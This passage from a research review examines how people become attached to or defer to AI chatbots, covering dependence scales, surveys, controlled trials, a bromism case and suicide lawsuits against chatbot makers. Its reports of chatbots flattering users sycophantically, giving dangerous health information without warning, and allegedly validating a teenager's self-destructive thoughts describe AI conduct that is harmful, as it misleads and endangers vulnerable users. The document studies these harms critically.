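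This objection does not apply to the rival 18-item LLMs Dependence Scale, which also draws on addiction theory but separates functional from "existential" dependence. Existential dependence covers identity, companionship and managing emotions, which makes it closer to co-dependency than anything in the LLM-D12.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, points out that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Researchers who borrow the criteria for another addiction assume that heavy chatbot use resembles it. Yankouskaya and colleagues think it does not, partly because their own statements about symptoms such as loss of control performed badly and were removed. But the first seven statements they removed were all worded in reverse, including "I spend exactly the time and have the conversations I need, without exceeding."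 People often answer reverse-worded statements inconsistently, as Tran and colleagues note when discussing the one that remained. The scale may therefore omit loss of control because of how the researchers worded the statements about it.

Addiction scales do have the advantage of measuring harm. Someone who reports that a chatbot has caused conflict at home and that they cannot cut down has described a problem, whatever they use it for. The LLM-D12 is better at showing which pattern a user has, so researchers could give people both questionnaires and measure how often a high relationship score comes with harm. According to Tran and colleagues, there is currently little evidence linking dependency on language models to worse well-being, thinking or social life, and it would be premature to treat such dependency as a problem in itself.

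### Companion apps for work and assistants for comfort

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) show why classifying people by the product they use does not work in *Digital Companionship*, the later version of *She's Like a Person but Better*. They surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom had used the chatbot for at least a month and for more than three hours a week. Participants ranked 16 roles by how well each described the way they treated the chatbot. The table shows average ranks for five of these roles, with 16 as the highest.

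| Role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Adviser | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| Therapist | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Friend | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| Partner | 2.7 | 10.0 |

The products clearly differ, and few people treat ChatGPT as a partner. But "adviser" came third among ChatGPT users and second, just behind "friend", among Replika users.

Manoli and colleagues distinguish cognitive trust, such as being willing to take the chatbot's advice about school or work, from affective trust, such as being willing to admit one's worst mistakes to it. De Duro (2025) and three co-authors built a separate questionnaire on the same distinction and also found two factors in the answers of 1,000 Americans. Replika users had much more affective trust in their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, averaging 5.7 compared with 4.0, but their cognitive trust was almost identical, at 4.6 and 4.5. So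 people who are attached to a companion may be just as ready to take its advice as people who think of their chatbot as a tool. The survey can't show whether they actually take the advice or whether they should.

Manoli and colleagues then interviewed 15 users of each product. About half of the Replika users also used it for practical purposes, such as getting help with writing or learning a language. About a third of the ChatGPT users went to it for emotional support. One man started asking ChatGPT for medical information after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition, and came to confide in it. A woman with a disability that kept her mostly at home had two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend.

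These were heavy users who volunteered, and a third of 15 is only five people, so the proportions are weak evidence about ordinary users. But the cases are enough to show that a rule based on the product will misclassify people in both directions, counting the Replika user practising a language as attached and missing the father confiding in ChatGPT.

Users may also carry their way of relating to one chatbot over to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then asked 110 of them to talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot called Study Bot. At first, participants saw it differently from their own companions. From the third week, their views of the two began to converge, and how they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot. If people do carry over a way of relating, the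 product's label is even less informative. Because all the participants already had a companion, the study can't show whether a newcomer would come to see Study Bot in the same way.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Alistair Jones, writing for Singapore Management University, reports that Replika claims more than 42 million users worldwide and that Character.AI was said to have 20 million a month, over half of them under 24. These figures count people who use an app, many of whom may have tried it only briefly or only for storytelling.

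General-purpose assistants probably account for more of the people who seek comfort from AI, because far more people use them. If one in 30 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users sought comfort from it, that would be about 27 million people, more than Character.AI's total reported monthly users. The true share may be higher. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and about a tenth of Replika users used theirs for practical purposes.

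The figure of a fifth can be consistent with Anthropic's finding that only 2.9% of conversations with Claude were affective, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of conversations. If a fifth of users sought comfort in one of every seven of their conversations, and the others never did, about 2.9% of all conversations would be affective.

Estimates of dependence vary far more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment is about 500 times smaller. The gap is too large to plausibly reflect a real difference between the two groups of users, and neither figure means much without its definition. A questionnaire that finds some dependence in three-quarters of users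 is mostly recording that people find chatbots useful or pleasant, while OpenAI was looking for signs of something rare and worrying.

In the UK sample, LLM-D12 scores averaged about 21 for instrumental dependency and 14 for relationship dependency, each on a scale from 6 to 36. In the Spanish sample, the averages were about 16 and 13. The relationship averages mean that the typical participant disagreed with most of the relationship statements. These scores don't show how common dependency is in the general population, because both studies recruited existing users of large language models online, and the Spanish one excluded anyone who neither used a model regularly nor felt dependent on it. The lower Spanish scores could reflect the country, the translation or the way the researchers found participants.

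### Loneliness and well-being

Surveys on loneliness seem to contradict each other. Maurich Novelli and colleagues cite research in several countries that strongly associates emotional attachment to chatbots with feeling supported and less lonely. But in the survey by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users were somewhat more depressed than ChatGPT users. They also reported more loneliness, though that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

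Companion app users can be lonelier than non-users even if the app makes them less lonely. Suppose that people who take up an app start with a loneliness of 8 out of 10 and the app lowers it to 7, while people who never use one are at 4. A survey would find that users are much lonelier than non-users, and the users would correctly report that the app had helped.

Suppose instead that the users started at 6, began staying in to talk to the chatbot, and rose to 7. The survey would again find 7 against 4. A single survey can't show whether an app relieves loneliness or causes it. Asking users whether the app helped only partly solves this, because someone who feels better after each conversation may not notice that they are going out less.

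Following the same people for longer would show whether loneliness or chatbot use changed first. If lonelier people later used chatbots more, and heavier users later became lonelier, each might be increasing the other. But other events could produce the same pattern. A man whose wife dies may talk to a chatbot more that month and feel lonelier for the rest of the year as his friends stop calling, even if the chatbot did not make him lonelier.

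Averages may also hide opposite effects in different people. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 active users of AI companions and argue that age and attachment style (how secure or anxious a person tends to be in close relationships) affect the intimacy that lonely people form with them. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance, or a chatbot that has become central to how someone manages their feelings. If the first group is unaffected, the second benefits and the third suffers, a study comparing hours of use with loneliness could find no effect.

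The scoping review on mental health harms describes a survey of 283 people with mental health problems, whose reported experiences with AI companions included social withdrawal, distress and a sense of relying on the AI too much. Such reports should be taken seriously, particularly from people who have little reason to blame a product they chose. But they can't show how common these experiences are among users in general, or whether the same people would have withdrawn without the AI.

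The research is weak on whether chatbots make people lonelier. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 22 empirical studies of engagement with and dependence on conversational AI, and judged that 16 provided lower-leverage evidence and six moderate. Yan selected and graded the studies alone and did not keep complete records of the searches, so another reader might grade some studies differently. A larger questionnaire survey would not help much, because answering the question requires researchers to randomly assign who uses a chatbot and how.

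## What controlled experiments show about friendly framing, personal talk and advice

Experiments are better than surveys at showing cause and effect because researchers randomly assign people a chatbot or a topic to discuss, so the groups should be alike at the start. But researchers can't assign someone to see a chatbot as a friend. They can only change things that may lead to this, such as the chatbot's tone, the topic or how the chatbot describes itself, and measure what happens.

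### A month of talking to ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text chat, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person a daily personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for), a daily non-personal topic (such as how history shaped technology), or a free choice of topic. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

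Questionnaires measured loneliness (from 1 to 4), socializing with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use (1 to 5). Emotional dependence here means distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use means compulsive use with bad consequences.

The table shows how final scores differed after the researchers adjusted for people's earlier scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. A dash means they reported no clear difference.

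| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Socializing | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics rather than free choice | Yes | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Neutral voice rather than text | Yes | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | Yes | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | No | – | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
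| Trusting the chatbot more | No | – | – | +0.13 | +0.05 |

Topic had small effects. The 0.06 difference in dependence, for example, is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary.

Dependence rose with daily chatbot use, but surprisingly, it rose faster among people assigned non-personal topics than among those free to choose their topics. So somebody who spends 20 minutes a day asking about budgeting may end up more dependent than somebody who spends the same time talking about whatever they like. At average levels of use, personal topics went with slightly more loneliness and less dependence, but they made no clear difference to either among heavier users. These results fit poorly with the view that intimate conversation creates dependence and practical conversation is safe.

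Fang and colleagues suggest these heavy users may come to need the chatbot to make decisions and solve problems. If so, much of what the questionnaire recorded as emotional dependence could be functional dependence.

The result is also weaker evidence than a trial usually provides, because the researchers assigned the topics but people chose how long to talk. Someone who willingly discusses the history of technology for 20 minutes a day is probably different from someone who discusses gratitude for that long, so the heavy users in each group may have differed from the start. Comparing people by their scores after the first week is sounder. Among those who already showed more problematic use by then, non-personal topics made it worse and personal topics reduced it.

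Two other features of the trial limit all its findings on dependence. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of week one, so they missed any earlier change. Also, fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). People who found the daily chats tedious or upsetting may have been the most likely to leave.

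Among people who spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot, those with the engaging voice ended the month less dependent than those who typed, so the voice seems to have done no harm at equal use. But a friendly voice might do harm by keeping people talking, and people with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest tenth of users, whose dependence increased and whose socializing declined, most often had the engaging voice and a free choice of topic. The text version was also not cold, since it gave empathetic replies more often than either voice.

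### Why the finding about friends is only a correlation

People who saw ChatGPT as a friend socialized less and were more dependent on it at the end of the month. The researchers had not assigned anyone to see it that way, and they asked about it only after the trial. As in the surveys, seeing the chatbot as a friend may have made people socialize less, or something else may have caused both.

Trust was also associated with dependence, with a coefficient about three times as large as friendship's. The two scales may not be comparable, so this doesn't show that trust matters more. But the correlation between friendship and dependence is no particular reason to worry about friendship and ignore trust, which is closer to deference.

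People who thought the chatbot could recognize and care about their negative feelings socialized slightly more than others did, so not every human-like impression went with a worse result.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

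### Whom people turn to next

The same trial measured whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share who would choose an AI rose from 32% to 43% among those assigned personal topics and from 25% to 34% among those with a free choice, but barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics. The share who would choose a human fell from 83% to 72% in the personal group, clearly more than in the non-personal group.

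This is good evidence that talking to an AI about personal matters makes people more willing to do so again. Emotional reliance and dependence can also move in different directions, since the people assigned personal topics shifted most towards preferring the AI as a confidant, yet scored slightly lower on dependence than people with a free choice. Someone may like to take their troubles to a chatbot without being upset when it is unavailable. But Shi and colleagues asked only about preferences, so we don't know whether anyone called their friends less.

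In a separate essay, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this pattern path dependence, meaning that one choice makes a similar choice more likely next time. They argue that this effect is stronger with an AI than with a person because the AI is always available and never tired or distracted.

In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They then had a single five-minute text conversation with one or the other, assigned largely at random and regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

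Talking to an AI for five minutes hardly changed people's preferences overall, as about 68% of those who got the AI had already preferred it. Among those who got a stranger, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who warmed to talking to a human, perhaps because they found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected.

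The two questions differed because the first was about the experience people had just recalled and the second was about a future one. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got the AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who got a human. But the experiments also support a more hopeful reading, that one decent conversation with a person makes people less inclined to prefer a machine. That person was a stranger, and a friend might have a larger effect.

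Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a stranger's on every measure. But a language model used to judge the transcripts rated the AI no more empathetic towards them than towards people who had wanted a human. The same kind of reply therefore seems to feel better to people who wanted it from an AI.

### Making an AI more or less friendly

A second large trial changed the AI's behaviour much more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model whose internal workings researchers can alter. In the long lists of numbers the model uses to represent text as it produces a reply, they found a pattern, called a steering vector, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding the pattern made the model joke, express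 feelings, claim to have had experiences and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

The researchers used five settings from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. This method is harder for users to override than an instruction to be friendly, and its strength is easier to control. In a preliminary test, 297 people confirmed that the model's replies became more relationship-seeking with each step up, with little loss of coherence.

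In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal subjects or UK policy, and gave some of them a model that remembered earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

The warm versions made people 6 points sadder, on a scale from 0 to 100, when conversations ended. The table gives other differences, also in points.

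| Outcome | Warm rather than cold AI | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |

Warmth had its largest effect on how people saw the AI, although the average participant still considered it more of a tool than a friend. The topic of conversation affected reliance more than warmth did. Kirk and colleagues count someone as more reliant if they want to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, act on its advice or use its information. This measure combines emotional reliance with something close to deference, so the trial can't show whether emotional conversations increased one or both.

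Attachment and enjoyment were highest at moderate warmth, around +0.5, and lower at the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would score about +0.3 on the same scale, close to the level that produced the most attachment.

With repeated use, how much people liked the AI diverged from how much they wanted it. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, and it increased faster with the warm versions. Much of this rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

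About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm AI instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one extra person in every 11 when people who discuss emotional subjects with a warm AI are compared with people who discuss politics with a cold one. These numbers are worrying for products with millions of users, but they describe trends in ratings over four weeks and don't show that anyone's work, sleep or friendships suffered.

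At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did, some presumably only out of politeness. Those who did were much sadder about conversations ending than the rest. But on average, people said goodbye to warm and cold versions about equally often, because they were also fairly likely to say goodbye to the coldest one. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. People were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation, though the researchers had not randomly assigned them to the longer or shorter study.

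The warm AI improved people's mood after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. It increased attachment but had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact), where companies advertise benefits and critics expect harm. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

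Personal conversation reduced dependence in the ChatGPT trial and increased reliance in this one, but the two month-long trials measured different things. Somebody who acts on an AI's advice and wants to tell it about their day may not feel distressed without it. The comparison groups also differed. The free-choice group in the ChatGPT trial could discuss personal matters whenever they wanted, while people assigned to UK policy in this trial were supposed to stick to politics. In both trials, a month of personal conversation did slightly less for how people felt than the comparison condition did.

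### How often people follow personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing deference on personal matters. The researchers recruited 2,302 UK adults, most of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked to it about hobbies and also received some suggestions. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

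Giving the chatbot personal details, such as people's answers to earlier questionnaires, raised the rate at which they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The stakes made no clear difference. More than 60% of people followed advice even when it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

Three-quarters is a high rate of following advice, but it doesn't show how often people deferred to the chatbot's judgement over their own. Someone told to go to bed earlier may have intended to anyway. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that they weren't all doing what they had already planned. But the researchers relied on self-reports, and some people may have said they followed the advice to be polite. The study also had no group advised by a human, so we can't tell whether people follow a chatbot's advice more readily than a sensible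 friend's.

Luettgau and colleagues worry that people did not become more cautious as the stakes rose. Their lack of caution would be a mistake if the advice were bad, but most of it seems to have been sound. A safety filter blocked harmful messages, and the researchers judged that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages would have been potentially harmful without it. Following good advice about a serious problem is appropriate reliance. To test for overreliance, researchers would have to give some people bad advice about serious matters such as their marriages, and ethics committees should not allow that.

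Some evidence suggests that people do not accept whatever an AI tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. This is reassuring about obviously weak arguments, but a fluent chatbot can argue convincingly for a bad decision.

The advice did little for well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about the problem, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. The simplest explanation is that people who are ready to change something tend both to take advice and to feel better.

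Symptoms of depression or anxiety got meaningfully worse in about 6% to 8% of people, at similar rates in every group. Without the control group, the advice could have seemed to cause those cases. The trial involved one conversation with a general sample of adults, so it can't rule out harm to someone in a crisis who asks a chatbot for advice every night.

### Friendliness, flattery and wrong answers

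Researchers can safely give people wrong answers to trivia questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice trivia questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. One question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot sometimes named a kind of mosquito. Some people got a warm chatbot and others a neutral one, and all could look things up elsewhere.

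People agreed with the warm chatbot more than the neutral one when it was wrong. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a friendly manner can increase deference even when deference is a mistake. Access to other sources did not solve the problem. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and some never checked. Each question was worth only 10 pence, so people may be more careful when the stakes are higher, as with a tax return.

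Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) seem to find the opposite in *COMPANIONSIM*. They used a language model to write 2,240 short conversations in which a chatbot either behaved like a companion in some way or did not, and had people rate them. Companion-like behaviour made 628 Americans like the chatbot slightly less and trust it less as a source of information. In a larger study of 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria, it also made the chatbot seem less human and reduced emotional trust. Chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user, for instance by calling them "my darling" while answering a question, scored badly on all four ratings.

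The raters, however, were reading somebody else's conversation. An endearment that makes an onlooker cringe may please the person it is meant for, particularly after weeks of talking. Many of the behaviours were also fairly extreme, and people in Kirk and colleagues' trial did not much like the warmest setting either. *COMPANIONSIM* shows that a company can't assume a more intimate chatbot will make a better impression, but it leaves open whether a moderately friendly one has less influence on its own users.

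People's reported trust in an AI may also be a poor guide to how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,610 people and a chatbot that flattered its users. Some people read a warning that the AI was sycophantic, and others also read that this could affect them. Both warnings slightly reduced trust and willingness to return, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But people felt just as understood and cared for, and the AI influenced them as much as before. Labeling the chatbot only as an AI had no measurable effect.

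Flattery matters for both patterns because it can make a companion more pleasant and an adviser less accurate. *Tailored to you* reports that Cheng and colleagues found advice from several language models more sycophantic than advice from ordinary people. In follow-up experiments, sycophantic advice affected how people felt about their relationships with others. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was right to walk out of her sister's birthday dinner. If the chatbot, having heard only her account, takes her side, she may feel supported but also become less sympathetic to her sister.

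Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between overall sycophancy and whether people followed advice. When they examined the components of sycophancy separately, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. This is only a hint that flattery has an effect, because they did the analysis after seeing the other results and had not assigned anyone to be flattered. People who are keen to change might be more likely to follow advice anyway, and might also praise the chatbot and get praise in return.

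### What happens when only the label changes

Some experiments come close to an ideal test of relationship framing, which would give everyone the same replies and change only whether the chatbot was called a friend, an assistant or an expert.

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a chatbot described itself either as a stranger that would forget the conversation or as a lasting companion that would remember it. People were more comfortable confiding in the stranger when the chatbot asked about emotional matters in the first session. When it began with factual questions, that difference disappeared, and people enjoyed the companion more and were more willing to continue. Calling a chatbot a companion therefore doesn't automatically make people confide in it. As with people, it may help to start with something less personal.

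Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested how framing affects deference among 61 community health workers in rural India. Four chatbot designs gave the same health content: one neutrally, one by describing what other health workers usually do, one through stories from fellow workers, and one in the formal voice of the health department.

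The workers liked the storytelling version best, but they often trusted it even when it was wrong. They liked the health department's version least but were better at telling its good advice from its bad, because its bureaucratic tone prompted them to check. They accepted advice more uncritically from a peer's voice than from an authority's, which is the reverse of what one might expect if people deferred to an AI mainly because they placed it above themselves.

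The study was small, and the designs differed in wording and tone as well as in who seemed to be speaking. Health workers also have long experience of official instructions that don't suit village conditions, so they may have been unusually ready to question the department. People who see a chatbot as a brilliant doctor may react differently. Wadhwa and colleagues cite an experiment by Kollerup and colleagues in which changing how an AI dermatologist's ability and integrity were described changed how much people said they trusted it, although the underlying information stayed the same.

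There is fairly strong evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how people see it and how attached they become, and that personal conversation makes people more willing to confide in an AI again. Smaller studies provide some evidence that a warm or peer-like voice makes people more likely to accept a chatbot's mistakes. None of these experiments shows that seeing an AI as a friend itself causes the harm.

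Kirk and colleagues come closest, because their warm AI increased both friendship ratings and sadness when conversations ended. But the warmth may have caused each effect separately. A kind teacher's pupils may think of her as a friend and be sorry when term ends, but they might be just as sorry if they saw her only as a teacher. People who saw ChatGPT as a friend also socialized less, but this is only a correlation.

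Companies could expect some improvement from describing a warm chatbot as a tool if the friend label causes the trouble, but little if the warmth does. Researchers could test which is responsible by giving people the same chatbot for several months, randomly introducing it as a friend, an assistant or an expert, and including a few harmless errors in its answers. They could then measure how often people accepted the errors and how they coped when the chatbot was switched off for a week.

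## What individual cases and users' own accounts show

Researchers can't ethically run experiments on the worst outcomes, so the evidence on them comes from doctors, lawsuits and people who write online about the chatbots they use.

### A man who replaced his table salt

A 60-year-old man arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon developed hallucinations. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, report that he had bromism, which is poisoning from too much bromide. He had worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He then bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He recovered after about three weeks in hospital.

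This is a case of deference without attachment. Nothing suggests that the man felt anything for ChatGPT, and the same answer from a book would have made him just as ill. But he had studied nutrition at college and designed the experiment himself, so he seems to have relied on ChatGPT for only one fact. He would score zero for authority projection unless he also told ChatGPT that it knew best.

The fact may even have been correct, since bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors put a similar question to ChatGPT, it included bromide in its answer and noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. A pharmacist would almost certainly have asked. Lange advises users not to defer when they know something relevant that the AI has probably not considered. The man's plan to eat the bromide may have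 been such a fact, but he had no idea that it mattered.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, as the Indian fact-checking site BOOM notes in *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, so he may have ignored a warning. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which users should not treat ChatGPT's output as a sole source of truth or use it to diagnose or treat a health condition. OpenAI also told Live Science that it was training its products to prompt people to seek professional advice, according to the site's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

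Two lawsuits from 2026 allege harm from ChatGPT's medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges he delayed getting care because of ChatGPT's advice, until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He also alleges that the advice often came with spiritual guidance. If so, he may have deferred to ChatGPT on both subjects, and trust in its religious answers may have made the medical ones harder to doubt.

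### A companion and a homework helper

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns attachment. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 at age 14. She alleges that he spent months in a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. According to her complaint, he withdrew from other people, quit his school basketball team, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a single day without the character. If these allegations are true, he showed separation distress and emotional overreliance, neither of which required him to believe that the chatbot knew more than he did.

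The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports. She decided only whether the case could continue, not whether the chatbot had contributed to the death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so a jury is unlikely to decide that question.

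Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework, and that the conversations then became friendlier and he began to open up about his life. They allege that ChatGPT "had transitioned into the role of confidant and therapist", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that it encouraged and validated his most self-destructive thoughts, according to Courthouse News, and that OpenAI could have detected and stopped these conversations but did not.

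OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, it argued that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use.

The alleged change of role matters because a schoolboy who opens ChatGPT to do his chemistry homework, unlike one who opens a companion app, hasn't chosen a companion. He and his parents may not notice when it becomes one. The allegations concern deference as well as attachment, because someone who confides in a chatbot that seems to understand him may come to accept what it tells him about his own life.

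*Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the ChatGPT cases that California has grouped before one court in San Francisco. The group had 33 cases by December 1, 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families argue that design features of ChatGPT, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability.

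In one of the newest of these cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His father alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas about existence that he had not asked for. Mathias died by suicide in April 2026. In the family's account, ChatGPT did harm through a third kind of relationship, as a teacher rather than a friend or lover. A safety system that checked only for romance or declarations of friendship might have missed the danger.

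### Which link in the chain is weak

In the bromide case, the doctors had good evidence that bromide made the man ill, because his blood contained an enormous amount of it and he got better with treatment. But they had only his account of what ChatGPT told him. Adam Raine's parents have his conversations with ChatGPT, so there is much less doubt about what it wrote. The two sides in *Raine* disagree about whether he would have died without it.

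Either kind of case can show that harm can happen in a particular way. If a chatbot once gave a distressed teenager a dangerous answer, the company can look for the fault. Unlike a survey, a case can also show the order of events, such as whether somebody stopped seeing friends before or after starting to use the chatbot.

Individual cases show almost nothing about how common the harm is. Samples of recorded conversations are better evidence of that. Cases are also poor evidence of cause when the harm also happens without chatbots, as suicide does. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have talked to it in their last months, so a conversation before a death is not enough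 to show that the chatbot contributed. What the chatbot wrote and whether the person's behaviour changed afterwards are much better evidence. Bromism is different because it is now so rare that someone who asks a chatbot about chloride is very unlikely to develop it by coincidence.

The number of lawsuits doesn't show how often chatbots harm or help people. Most people who are harmed never sue, and people who were helped have no reason to. The suits also aren't all independent evidence. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, but they share the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

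### How people come to have an AI partner

Most people who love a chatbot will never be involved in a court case. Some of them post on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the community's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025.

In 10.2% of posts, the user became involved with an AI without planning to, most often after using it for practical tasks (6.6% of all posts). A deliberate start is described in 6.5% of posts, but only 2.3% say the user was looking for a relationship. The other deliberate starters mostly wanted relief from loneliness or something like therapy.

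These are percentages of posts, and five posts in six do not mention how the relationship began. Among those that do, about 61% describe an unplanned start and about one in seven describe a search for a relationship. The 2.3% figure therefore does not show what share of members wanted a partner.

Users' accounts of drifting into relationships with AI are quite similar. One member opened a ChatGPT account "to see what all the fuss was about", then added emoji, then please and thank you, then endearments, and finally a name, Edgar Bloom. Another spent several months on creative projects and problem-solving with an AI called Mac before any romance. No single step in either account looks like a decision to start a relationship with an AI. This fits the platform figures, in which 36.7% of posts mention ChatGPT or OpenAI, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. However, Replika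 has its own forum, so many of its users probably post there.

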